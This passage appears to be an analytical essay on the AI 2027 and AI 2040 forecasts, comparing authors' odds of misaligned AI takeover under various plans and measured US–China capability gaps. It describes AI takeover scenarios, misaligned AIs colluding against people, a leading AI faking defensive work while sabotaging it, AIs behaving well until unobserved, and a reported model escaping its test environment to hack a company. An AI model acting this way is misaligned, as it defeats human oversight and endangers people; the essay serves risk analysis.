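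The review also narrowed the disagreement with Christiano, who thought that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company gaining control of the government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than fighting the United States. Usually, the company's own AIs would already have taken it over. The race ending of AI 2027 follows much the same path. On this view, the lead over other AI projects needs to last only until the government trusts the leader's AI, so it could be much shorter than the lead needed to win a war.

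By then Kokotajlo was focusing less on decisive strategic advantage and more on points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome even if nobody has taken over yet. This makes the required lead harder to state in months, because people could lose control long before one project can defeat the others.

### A scenario that stops too early

Later in 2021, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast in the form of a story. He noted that authors usually choose an ending and arrange the plot to reach it, whereas real events go forwards. He therefore wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on.

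*What 2026 looks like* stops at 2026, before the stage at which a lead might decide who dominates, although Daniel Kokotajlo planned to continue the story until it reached something like a singularity, extinction or utopia. It has the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024. The restrictions actually came in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. This was a good prediction of a policy that would hold China back, but the scenario doesn't specify how many months behind China would be, or how large a lead would be enough for dominance.

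### What a few months are worth in AI 2027

In August 2027 of the story, American defence officials wonder whether an AI might be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent blind and defenceless. They also fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence or run propaganda campaigns better than any intelligence agency. China's leaders similarly conclude that small differences in AI will soon mean critical differences in military power. The AI Futures Project presents these views as its characters' worries, not as a forecast that a six-month lead would be enough. DeepCent is only two months behind at the time.

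Kokotajlo's old threshold, a lead equal to 30 years of ordinary progress, gives a rough check on the officials' fear. A six-month lead meets it if research is 60 times faster than usual. OpenBrain's speedup is about 50 in September, so the officials are roughly right by this rule. A two-month lead would need a speedup of 180, far more than OpenBrain has at the branch point. In the slowdown ending, its speedup reaches 200 by February 2028, and the lead it needs falls to 1.8 months.

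The comparison is approximate, because Kokotajlo's 30 years covered technology in general and OpenBrain's multiplier covers AI algorithms. But it fits the story. In both endings, DeepCent's AI is weaker than OpenBrain's and still bargains for a share of the future, so a lead of two or three months isn't enough for the stronger side to take everything.

The size of the two economies doesn't change this much. Suppose each country's industrial output doubles every year and one country is three months ahead on the same path. The leader's advantage is:

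2^(lead ÷ doubling time) = 2^(3/12) = 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19

With a three-month lead in growth, the leader makes 119 robots or missiles for every 100 the follower makes. This would be useful in a long war, but it wouldn't make a nuclear power surrender. If the follower started with twice as much industry, the leader would produce only about 60% as much as the follower, even with the same three-month lead.

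The table shows how many times as much the leader produces if both countries started with the same amount of industry.

| Time for output to double | 2-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 1.59 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 4 | 8 | 64 |

A lead of a few months makes a country's economic size decisive on its own only if output doubles every month or so. At slower rates, the country needs some other advantage, such as much better weapons or the ability to disable its opponent's computers. An economy that grows by 3% a year is only 2.4 times as large after 30 years, so in Kokotajlo's historical cases, too, a leader with a 30-year advantage would have won mainly because its weapons were better.

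Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. In the example above, the leader would still produce 1.19 times as much after ten years. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio increases, because the leader reaches each faster rate first. He thinks the worst case is a sudden jump, such as the discovery of nanotechnology or an algorithm that gets much more out of the same computing power. Whoever finds it first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else, and then take over.

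A leader could also turn a short lead into a long one by stopping its rival from growing. If the follower's output stood still while the leader's doubled every year, the leader's output would be eight times as large after three years. The first few months would matter because they gave the leader enough skill at sabotage to hold its rival back. China's superintelligence does this to the Americans in the slow branch of Dean's scenario.

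### Buterin's case for defence

In the forecasts discussed so far, the follower has had to match the leader's ability to attack. Buterin thinks it may need much less, because defending can be easier than attacking. He objects that AI 2027 gives the leading AI almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences hardly improve, which he finds inconsistent with the scenario's own claim that medicine will have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He doesn't argue about how soon superintelligence will arrive, though he expects it later than 2027. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and replied to it point by point.

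In the race ending, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly and later kill almost everyone within hours. Buterin thinks existing ideas could make this much harder:

- Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four.
- People who learned at once that they were infected could isolate themselves, which would reduce it by another factor of three.
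- Even a crude boost to the immune system could add a factor of 1.5.

Together these reduce transmission 18-fold, near the top of Buterin's estimate of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A person with measles is usually said to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so stopping it would take a reduction near the top of his range. Constant genetic sequencing of environmental samples could also reveal a new virus before the AI triggered it.

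Installing sensors, lamps and filters in buildings would normally take many years. But Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030, as it does in the story, the second-strongest AI should be able to install them. He doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he thinks a good chance of the attack partly failing might deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

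These defences fail if the leading AI already controls the local authorities that run them, hacks them all at once, or persuades everyone that they are unnecessary. Buterin is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He admits that an attacker would find many bugs if it alone had a superintelligent bug-finding tool, but he thinks that if everyone had such tools, developers could find the bugs before releasing their software. This is an argument for keeping the gap between projects small, because the follower's tools must be able to find the bugs that the leader's would.

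He makes the same argument about persuasion. A person facing a superintelligent persuader should have their own loyal AI, slightly less intelligent than the persuader, to point out the manipulation. Not everyone would need one immediately. If the important decisions all happen within a few years, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have them.

Buterin concludes that defence becomes unrealistic mainly when one project gets very far ahead. He therefore considers it dangerous to help an American company win the race against China, even if the company means well. If its AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be able to resist it. A large lead leaves time for alignment work, but he worries more about what happens if that work fails.

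### How much of a gap can defenders survive?

Kokotajlo agreed that the real outcome would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, perhaps a war instead of a single successful attack. He said that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He also agreed that building one dominant, aligned AI shouldn't be the only plan, and said he would prefer international regulation of AGI development. And he accepted that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could prepare against any particular attack, such as a biological weapon.

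But he considered a six-month gap probably too large. A defender that far behind might lose because the stronger AI found a different strategy or a way to sabotage the defender's preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the takeoff. This is his clearest guess about how small the gap must be, but it concerns whether an aligned AI could hold off a misaligned one. The lead one country would need to dominate another might be different.

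Tom Davidson, also commenting on the repost, thought a six-month lead would be too short for a takeover, because building enough physical infrastructure would take years. He saw this as a reason not to merge all the American projects into one. The figures above support him if the outcome depends on production, since a six-month lead gives the leader only 1.41 times as much output when output doubles every year. If the outcome depends on hacking or an unexpected strategy, Kokotajlo's view seems more plausible.

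Davidson's answer also assumes that an aligned rival exists. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's main rival is DeepCent, whose AI is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese AI to check OpenBrain's advice anyway. Kokotajlo imagines that by 2028 the leading AI companies have bought up, partnered with or crushed most of their competitors. He also expects that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months. If so, the time spent aligning an AI would put its developer outside the gap he was hopeful about.

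Another difficulty is that the leading AI might be the one inventing the defences. Kokotajlo thinks it could make a show of pursuing many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain test for this by separately asking human experts and its AI for the 50 most promising ideas. If the AI missed an excellent one, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train it not to do so again. Kokotajlo doubted that OpenBrain's staff would agree on what such evidence meant. He compared their position to that of people who want OpenAI to limit its own power today. Outside experts could probably list ten good reforms that the company isn't making, but few people would see that as proof of bad intentions.

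He also distinguished between surviving the first attack and winning the war. France might protect its power grid and networks against superintelligent hackers, but in the race ending the American and Chinese AIs have already joined forces, so France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from factories in both countries. Even a very good defence might only delay its defeat.

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected that more competitors wouldn't help if all of them were misaligned, because they could cooperate against people and divide the gains. Other commenters suggested that people might get one misaligned AI to help against two others by promising it 80% of the resources of outer space, since it would get only a third by joining them. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer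 needed them. Davidson thought laws and courts might make human promises more credible than those between AIs planning a coup. Finnveden thought people would probably fail to offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

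## The odds authors give to each ending

Kokotajlo gave no percentages with his guesses about safe and unsafe gaps, and AI 2027 gives none for its two endings. Its authors have since given many odds in interviews and in AI 2040, though mostly on somewhat different questions.

### No odds at the branch point

Kokotajlo described how the endings came about in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, recorded on 9 September 2025. The first draft had only the race ending, because at each step the authors wrote the continuation that seemed most plausible. They also wanted a good ending but had no time to write another story from scratch, so they assumed that things would turn out all right and looked for the smallest change that could plausibly lead there.

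The slowdown ending could be the most likely way for humans to stay in control and still be unlikely overall. For example, if humans stay in control in 30% of futures, and 40% of those look like the slowdown ending, that ending has a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4).

AI 2027 has one branch point, where readers choose between a race ending and a slowdown ending. It gives no odds there, although some accounts say it does. The closest thing to odds is the committee's 6–4 vote, but the majority favors racing in the race ending and slowing down in the slowdown ending. The vote can't be read as a probability, because each ending would then have a 60% chance.

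Both endings also require the takeoff to happen in 2027. On 3 August 2026, Kokotajlo told the legal publication Lawfare that it probably wouldn't happen by the end of 2027 but probably would by 2030. He must therefore give each ending, as dated, less than a 50% chance, even before considering how the committee votes. In the 2025 interview he also gave a 10–20% chance that AGI would take much longer than about ten years, perhaps because funding and interest collapse for decades, which would rule out both endings.

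### What the catastrophe figures cover

Kokotajlo's most often quoted estimate is a 70% chance of catastrophe, which *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports he has cited in interviews. The figure usually attributed to Scott Alexander is about 20%. It is hard to tell how much they really disagree without knowing what question each was answering. One might mean human extinction and the other any permanent loss of control, or one might assume that the race continues while the other allows for government intervention.

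In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo stated his conditions more clearly but his odds more vaguely. According to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July, he thinks loss of control is "more likely than not" under current race conditions. A week later he told Lawfare that people will "most likely" lose control if companies race and let AIs build their successors. He added that he would find even a 10% chance pretty scary. Both quoted phrases are consistent with 70%, but also with 55% or 95%.

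Alexander gives more detailed odds on the speed of takeoff in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than a year to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that clearly outthinks the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten, a 50% chance that it will take less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten.

A gap of under a year is roughly the pace of AI 2027, so Alexander thinks takeoff will probably be slower than in the scenario he helped write. The same lead is worth less in a slower takeoff, because three months is a quarter of a one-year takeoff but only a sixteenth of a four-year one.

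### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research who later co-wrote AI 2040, linked odds of takeover directly to the time available for safety. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, published in October 2025, he describes what people should do at five levels of support for safety work:

- **Plan A** needs strong international cooperation, which buys about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff.
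- **Plan B** has the US government secure a lead of one to three years and use it for safety.
- **Plan C** relies on the leading company, which spends a lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment. It then hands over to AIs quickly, perhaps in a "janky" way.
- **Plan D** leaves the work to a small team inside a company that otherwise gives safety little support. The team has limited computing power and tries to prepare a plausibly safe handover.
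- **Plan E** applies when almost nobody is working on the problem, so the priority is to build political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is closest to his Plan C, though OpenBrain's two-month lead is at the very bottom of that plan's range. The race ending is closer to Plan D, since OpenBrain does some safety work while continuing at almost full speed.

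### The odds in AI 2040

AI 2040 presents its own versions of these plans as options for the United States from 2029. Eli Lifland compared them in a supplement, and the figures below are his estimates as reported by Hamamoto. They are less certain than Kokotajlo's own words because Hamamoto's article is second-hand, and the Japanese consulting firm that published it produced it with the help of AI. The takeover column is 100% minus Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AIs.

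| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Misaligned takeover | Great future | Chance that this plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together and verify it | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and uses the time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
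| C | The leading company burns some of its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

The takeover and great-future columns assume that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' odds that each plan happens. These are easy to confuse, and Hamamoto first reported the 42% chance of a great future under Plan A as the team's chance of success, then corrected it. Combining that 42% with the 3–15% chance that Plan A happens gives a 1–6% chance that the world follows Plan A and gets a great future.

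Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact values but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. AI 2040 also includes Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. The authors have some sympathy for this plan, but Lifland gives no outcome odds for it in his comparison.

The 80,000 Hours interview summary gives a different range for Plan A, 5–20%. It refers to "Plan A (or something like it)", which would include looser versions of the deal and so should have higher odds. The ranges may also come from different dates or groups of authors.

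In the Lawfare interview, the host, Kevin Frazier, said Kokotajlo had since raised his own odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered those for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the numbers. Frazier linked the change to a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Earlier in the interview, Kokotajlo said he was encouraged that 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

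Plan A gained only three points, but Plan D lost ten, so the gap between them narrowed from 15 points to two. The other seven points Plan D lost must have gone to other outcomes. Some may have gone to Plan C+, since Kokotajlo also said that serious domestic regulation might come before a deal with China, though neither he nor Frazier said that any did.

### How bad is Plan A if it happens?

According to the same 80,000 Hours summary, Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even under Plan A, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a chance of about 17%, close to his estimate.

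Hamamoto reports that AI 2040's individual authors put the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under Plan A at 70–81%, which leaves a 19–30% chance of takeover. Kokotajlo's 15% is below that range. He may have been less precise in conversation, or the two figures may refer to different outcomes. If misaligned AIs took over and let people live comfortably, someone could count that as a takeover but not a total catastrophe.

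Greenblatt's 2025 figure of 7% is lower still. His Plan A describes an idealised level of cooperation, while AI 2040 follows one particular deal, which could be badly run or fall apart. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that he became more pessimistic, although he may have.

### Six authors, one scenario

AI 2040 presents a single agreed storyline, but its authors disagree about how dangerous it is. Hamamoto gives some of their individual odds, including those of Brendan Halstead, who modelled covert projects for the scenario.

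| Author | Takeover if the leader burns its lead (Plan C) | Takeover in a race (Plan D) | Chance that Plan D happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 70% | 90% | 30%, later 20% |
| Larsen | 70% | – | 50% |
| Lifland | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Dean | 50% | – | 30% |
| Halstead | 33% | – | – |
| Greenblatt | 20% | 45% | 28% |

These odds aren't all based on the same assumptions. Lifland, for example, gives 60% for Plan C in his comparison but about 50% here. But the forecasters disagree by much more than that. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the odds of a takeover under Plan C at more than three times Greenblatt's estimate.

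Kokotajlo and Greenblatt agree more closely on how much a slowdown would help. Kokotajlo estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan C would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and Greenblatt estimates 25. But that is more than half of Greenblatt's estimate of the risk under Plan D, and less than half of Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's figures also provide a rough check on his 70%. Suppose that Plan A has a 15% chance of happening and a 15% chance of catastrophe, and Plan D has a 30% chance of happening and a 90% chance of takeover. If the remaining 55% is about as dangerous as Plan C, the total is:

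0.15 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.70 ≈ 0.68

That is very close to 70%, so that figure makes sense as an overall probability that already includes the chance of governments slowing AI down. With his August odds for Plans A and D, the total falls to 64%, so by these numbers the July incident and the response to it were good news on balance, but only by about four points.

The estimate depends heavily on the 55%. If that part had a 50% risk instead, perhaps because it included a successful shutdown, the original total would be 57%.

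The same calculation shows why Kokotajlo recommends Plan A even though he thinks it probably won't happen. He gives it a 15% chance, but it contributes almost 13 of the about 32 percentage points of futures without a catastrophe, or roughly two fifths.

### Why the months don't explain the odds

In Lifland's comparison, the reduction in takeover risk per extra month of lead varies widely between plans. Plan C takes only about a month longer than Plan D and lowers the risk by 15 points. Plan C+ takes about five months longer than Plan C but lowers the risk by only five more points. Going from the slower version of Plan B to Plan A adds three years and lowers the risk by 22 points, or about 0.6 points a month.

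One extra month of research probably wouldn't change the odds by 15 points. The plans also differ in who makes the decisions and how many resources they put into safety. A company that voluntarily stops while it is ahead probably takes the danger seriously, and would behave differently in the other months too. Lifland expects 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A, which also has 200,000 times as much computing power for safety.

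A lead doesn't make anyone safer unless the leader uses it. Lifland's odds put the risk of takeover at 60% if a company with enough of a lead follows Plan C and 75% if it races, so the risk is 67.5% if the company is equally likely to do either. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the same two-month lead in both endings, and the committee decides whether to use it.

### Is the slowdown ending realistic?

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks only the race ending is realistic. AI 2027 accepts a good part of this criticism. In the 2025 interview, Kokotajlo said the slowdown ending shows "humanity getting quite lucky" and called it a terrifying path on which things could go wrong at any point. He stressed that it wasn't a recommendation.

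He also thinks most people at AI companies expect to solve alignment as they go along, so in practice they are heading for the race ending. He thinks a significant minority expect alignment to be difficult and want to get far enough ahead in the race that they can slow down to work on it, which is the strategy of the slowdown ending.

Kokotajlo's later comments make the ending look even less likely. In July 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that solving alignment would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. Failures can stay hidden, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation may behave well until it no longer has to. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes repeat a training run with a different design. Safety measures also take time and computing power.

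In the slowdown ending, AIs help with the research, which should speed it up. At 100 times human speed, three months would give each AI 25 years to think. But Kokotajlo thinks even ten years of work by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs at the level of human researchers could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. OpenBrain would need such AIs almost as soon as it stopped, even though it stopped because it couldn't trust the AI it had.

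AI 2040 comes closest to giving odds on this dispute. Hamamoto notes that it refers readers to the slowdown ending for what follows Plan C and to the race ending for what follows Plan D. If Harms were right, takeover would be almost certain under Plan C, but none of the six authors thinks it is. Kokotajlo and Larsen give a 30% chance of avoiding it, and Greenblatt gives about 80%.

But an ending also needs someone to choose it. Applying Lifland's outcome odds to the authors' ranges gives a rough chance for each combination:

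| Choice and result | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Race, then takeover | 25–50% × 75% | 19–38% |
| Race, but no takeover | 25–50% × 25% | 6–13% |
| Burn the lead, then takeover | 10–20% × 60% | 6–12% |
| Burn the lead, and no takeover | 10–20% × 40% | 4–8% |

On these figures, an outcome like the race ending is nearly five times as likely as one like the slowdown ending. Each specific story must be less likely than its row's figure, since the row covers many other ways for events to unfold. The plans also start in 2029, and the ratio could be different if takeoff began in 2027.

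The table also casts doubt on the claim that the slowdown ending is the most likely way for humans to stay in control. Racing and getting away with it has a higher chance than burning the lead successfully, because companies are more likely to race. Plan A and Plan C+ could also each add more to the chance of human control than burning the lead does. The authors wanted a good outcome that started at the branch point and changed the story as little as possible, which excludes most of these alternatives.

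Harms seems right that the slowdown ending is much less realistic than the race ending, but the authors' odds don't support calling the slowdown ending unrealistic. The authors disagree mainly about whether a few months of safety work would be enough, and experts who know the scenario equally well put the chance anywhere from 30% to 80%.

### From catastrophe to dominance

None of these figures is the probability that someone dominates. A takeover can leave one AI in charge or several, and people can avoid a takeover and still end up under one government or company. The chance of dominance is:

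T × s + (1 − T) × h

Here T is the chance of an AI takeover, s is the chance that a single AI system dominates if there is one, and h is the chance that a single project or state dominates if there isn't. Kokotajlo's 70% is an estimate of something like T. The authors give no figures for s or h, and the result depends on them:

| T | s | h | Chance of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
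| 70% | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | 87% |

Kokotajlo doesn't seem to assume that s is close to 100%. In the 2025 interview, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would decide almost everything. If those minds were misaligned and shared power, people would lose control, but no single system would dominate.

He does take h seriously. He ranks concentration of power second among the biggest problems with superintelligence, after loss of control. He told Lawfare that a chief executive with obedient superintelligences might be able to make a puppet of the US government, and that the other companies would probably be a few months behind and have much weaker AIs.

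Lifland's comparison gives some indirect evidence about h. Under Plan D, humans avoid a takeover in 25% of futures, but only 10% of all futures are great. The other 15% could include dictatorships, wars and more ordinary disappointments. So if humans keep control after a race, the future is less than great 60% of the time, compared with about 42% under Plan A. Only some of these futures would involve dominance, though, and one government could also dominate in a future that Lifland would call great.

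In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the United States dominates without an AI takeover, so the odds of dominance can differ greatly from the odds of takeover. In Veld's scenario, misaligned AIs get most of space through a bargain while a US-led government rules the Earth. An estimate of the odds of takeover would therefore need a rule for whether to count that outcome.

A longer lead could also reduce the risk of takeover while raising the chance of dominance. Kokotajlo's takeover risk falls from 90% under Plan D to 70% under Plan C. If s is 50% and h is 80% under both plans, the chance of dominance rises from 53% to 59%, because many of the futures in which the leader's safety work prevents a takeover end with the leader in charge.

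## How the stated leads compare with measured gaps

AI 2027 gives two leads that newer evidence can test. In the scenario, other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain in late 2025, and the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. Both figures compare each project's best model, including any kept in-house, while most outside testers see only released models. Within that limit, the measured gaps fit the DeepCent figure well, but they fit the three-to-nine-month figure only for companies in third place and below.

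### Two companies at the front

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for a model's general capability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

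Although the top model changed 17 times in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models up to June 2026, OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the time, including three stretches of six to seven months. In eight of the changes, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. In the other nine, first place moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A company can stay in first place for months while its closest rival is only weeks behind, though. The same scores show how long rivals took to catch up after some of OpenAI's records. Because scores are imprecise, the third column counts a rival as having caught up once it comes within one point.

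| OpenAI model | Released | First rival within one point | First rival to match or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Grok 4, after 2.8 months | Gemini 3 Pro, after 7.1 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, after 3.4 months | Gemini 3 Pro, after 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, after 1.8 months | Claude Opus 4.7, after 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, after 2.8 months | Claude Fable 5, after 3.2 months |
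| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, after 1.5 months | Claude Fable 5, after 1.5 months |

The seven-month figure for o3 is misleading, because xAI's Grok 4 missed o3's score by only 0.15 points. The third column is fairer. OpenAI set eight records from April 2025 to April 2026, and a rival came within a point of each after 1 to 3.4 months, or about two months on average. These figures give the lead on release day, when it is largest. A lead that starts at two months and shrinks to zero as a rival catches up averages about one month over that period.

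In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. To turn the two points into months, one needs the speed at which the best score rises, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year since September 2024:

gap in months = 12 × points behind ÷ points gained per year = 12 × 2 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.7

At 15 points a year, the gap is 1.6 months. Either way, second place is less than two months behind, while AI 2027 puts it three to nine months behind.

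Even this small gap may not be real. The 90% ranges for the top models extend about three points in each direction, equivalent to more than two months of progress, so the scores don't show which company is ahead. The order also depends on which tests are used. Astra has the best mathematics score, but Epoch AI gives it 164 on software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a different index, also ranked Fable 5.1 first that month and Astra second. In AI 2027, OpenBrain gets ahead by automating its own coding, so the software engineering score is probably more relevant, and Anthropic's is higher.

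The other companies are much further back. In August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155. OpenAI had released models with about the same scores five to eight months earlier. Google may be closer, since Flash is its line of smaller models, but judging by released models, all three companies' lags fall within AI 2027's range. AI 2027 describes one leader and a trailing group, whereas by late summer 2026 there were two leaders ahead of the rest.

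### How far behind China is

A second analysis by Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the best American model was at most one point better. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

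By the same rule, Epoch AI's newer scores put China 6.6 months behind the United States on 1 July 2026. China's best model then was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6, a score the United States had beaten by more than a point on 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro. In mid-July Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 and cut the lag to 4.4 months. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten K3, and the lag had grown to 5.9 months. The six-month lead that AI 2027 gives for mid-2026 falls within this range.

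The lag moves up and down like this because companies release models at intervals rather than continuously. A follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. One can count from the leader's next higher-scoring model, which understates the lag, or from its next lower-scoring model, which overstates it. The third way, which scaling01 prefers, is to draw a smooth line through the scores.

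The measured lag for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026 and which scored 151, depends on the method. It is five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the record-setting model with the next higher score, and 6.4 months behind GPT-5 Pro, the one with the next lower score. It is about 7.6 months when measured from the date Epoch AI's trend line passed 151. For Kimi K3, the three methods agree more closely, with lags of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

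According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) have been four months and eight points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. These figures don't quite match, because at 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be almost seven months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so China's lag is also roughly four to seven months, and the data don't support a much more precise estimate.

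### Cyberattacks and user preferences

The gap in one dangerous skill can be larger or smaller than the gap in general scores. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technical novice to those that need an expert with ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated networks, including one that requires a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

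GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best American models released four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

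The narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match them. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tests.

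The Stanford AI Index 2026 puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, which seems to contradict all of this. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) concludes that the gap has largely closed. But the 2.7% is a difference in ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the March 2026 ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model.

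Arena's ratings work like the chess ratings that Kokotajlo used to compare armies, so only the difference in points is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing how the models compare. A 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is close, but the ratings measure which answers people like, and many questions are too easy to separate two good models. A model could nearly match another on Arena and still be six months behind it at research or hacking.

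*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's earlier figure was lower, so the newspaper presumably used a different measure. Percentage gaps of this kind cannot be used to test a lead stated in months.

| Measured by | What it compares | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
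| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | General capability of American and Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking ability of closed and open-weight models | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability of closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of closed and open-weight models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of closed and open-weight models | 6–7 months |

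### How the authors graded the six months

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in 2026 and called the line about DeepCent being six months behind "basically right". It cited a gap of about four months on Epoch AI's index but suspected that the true gap was wider, because if China were only four months behind, it should already have had a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and it didn't seem to have one.

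The verdict is fair, but it is a weak test because the Chinese lag had averaged seven months since 2023, and anyone who expected it to stay about the same would have done as well.

The scenario's predictions about events that would change the lead were graded less favourably. In the scenario, China has begun to merge its AI projects and gather chips for them by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project concludes that this has not happened yet, because it thinks it would probably have heard. China is therefore about as far behind as the scenario predicted, but without having centralised its AI projects. That could mean that centralising would bring it closer, or that the scenario overestimated how much China needed to centralise.

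In the story, OpenBrain is also secure against cybercrime gangs and disgruntled employees by then. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic are that secure, because they aren't yet secure against their own AI agents, though it thinks their model weight security may be better than their overall security. If weights are also easier to steal than the scenario assumed, a theft that wipes out most of the American lead is more plausible.

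### What keeps China close

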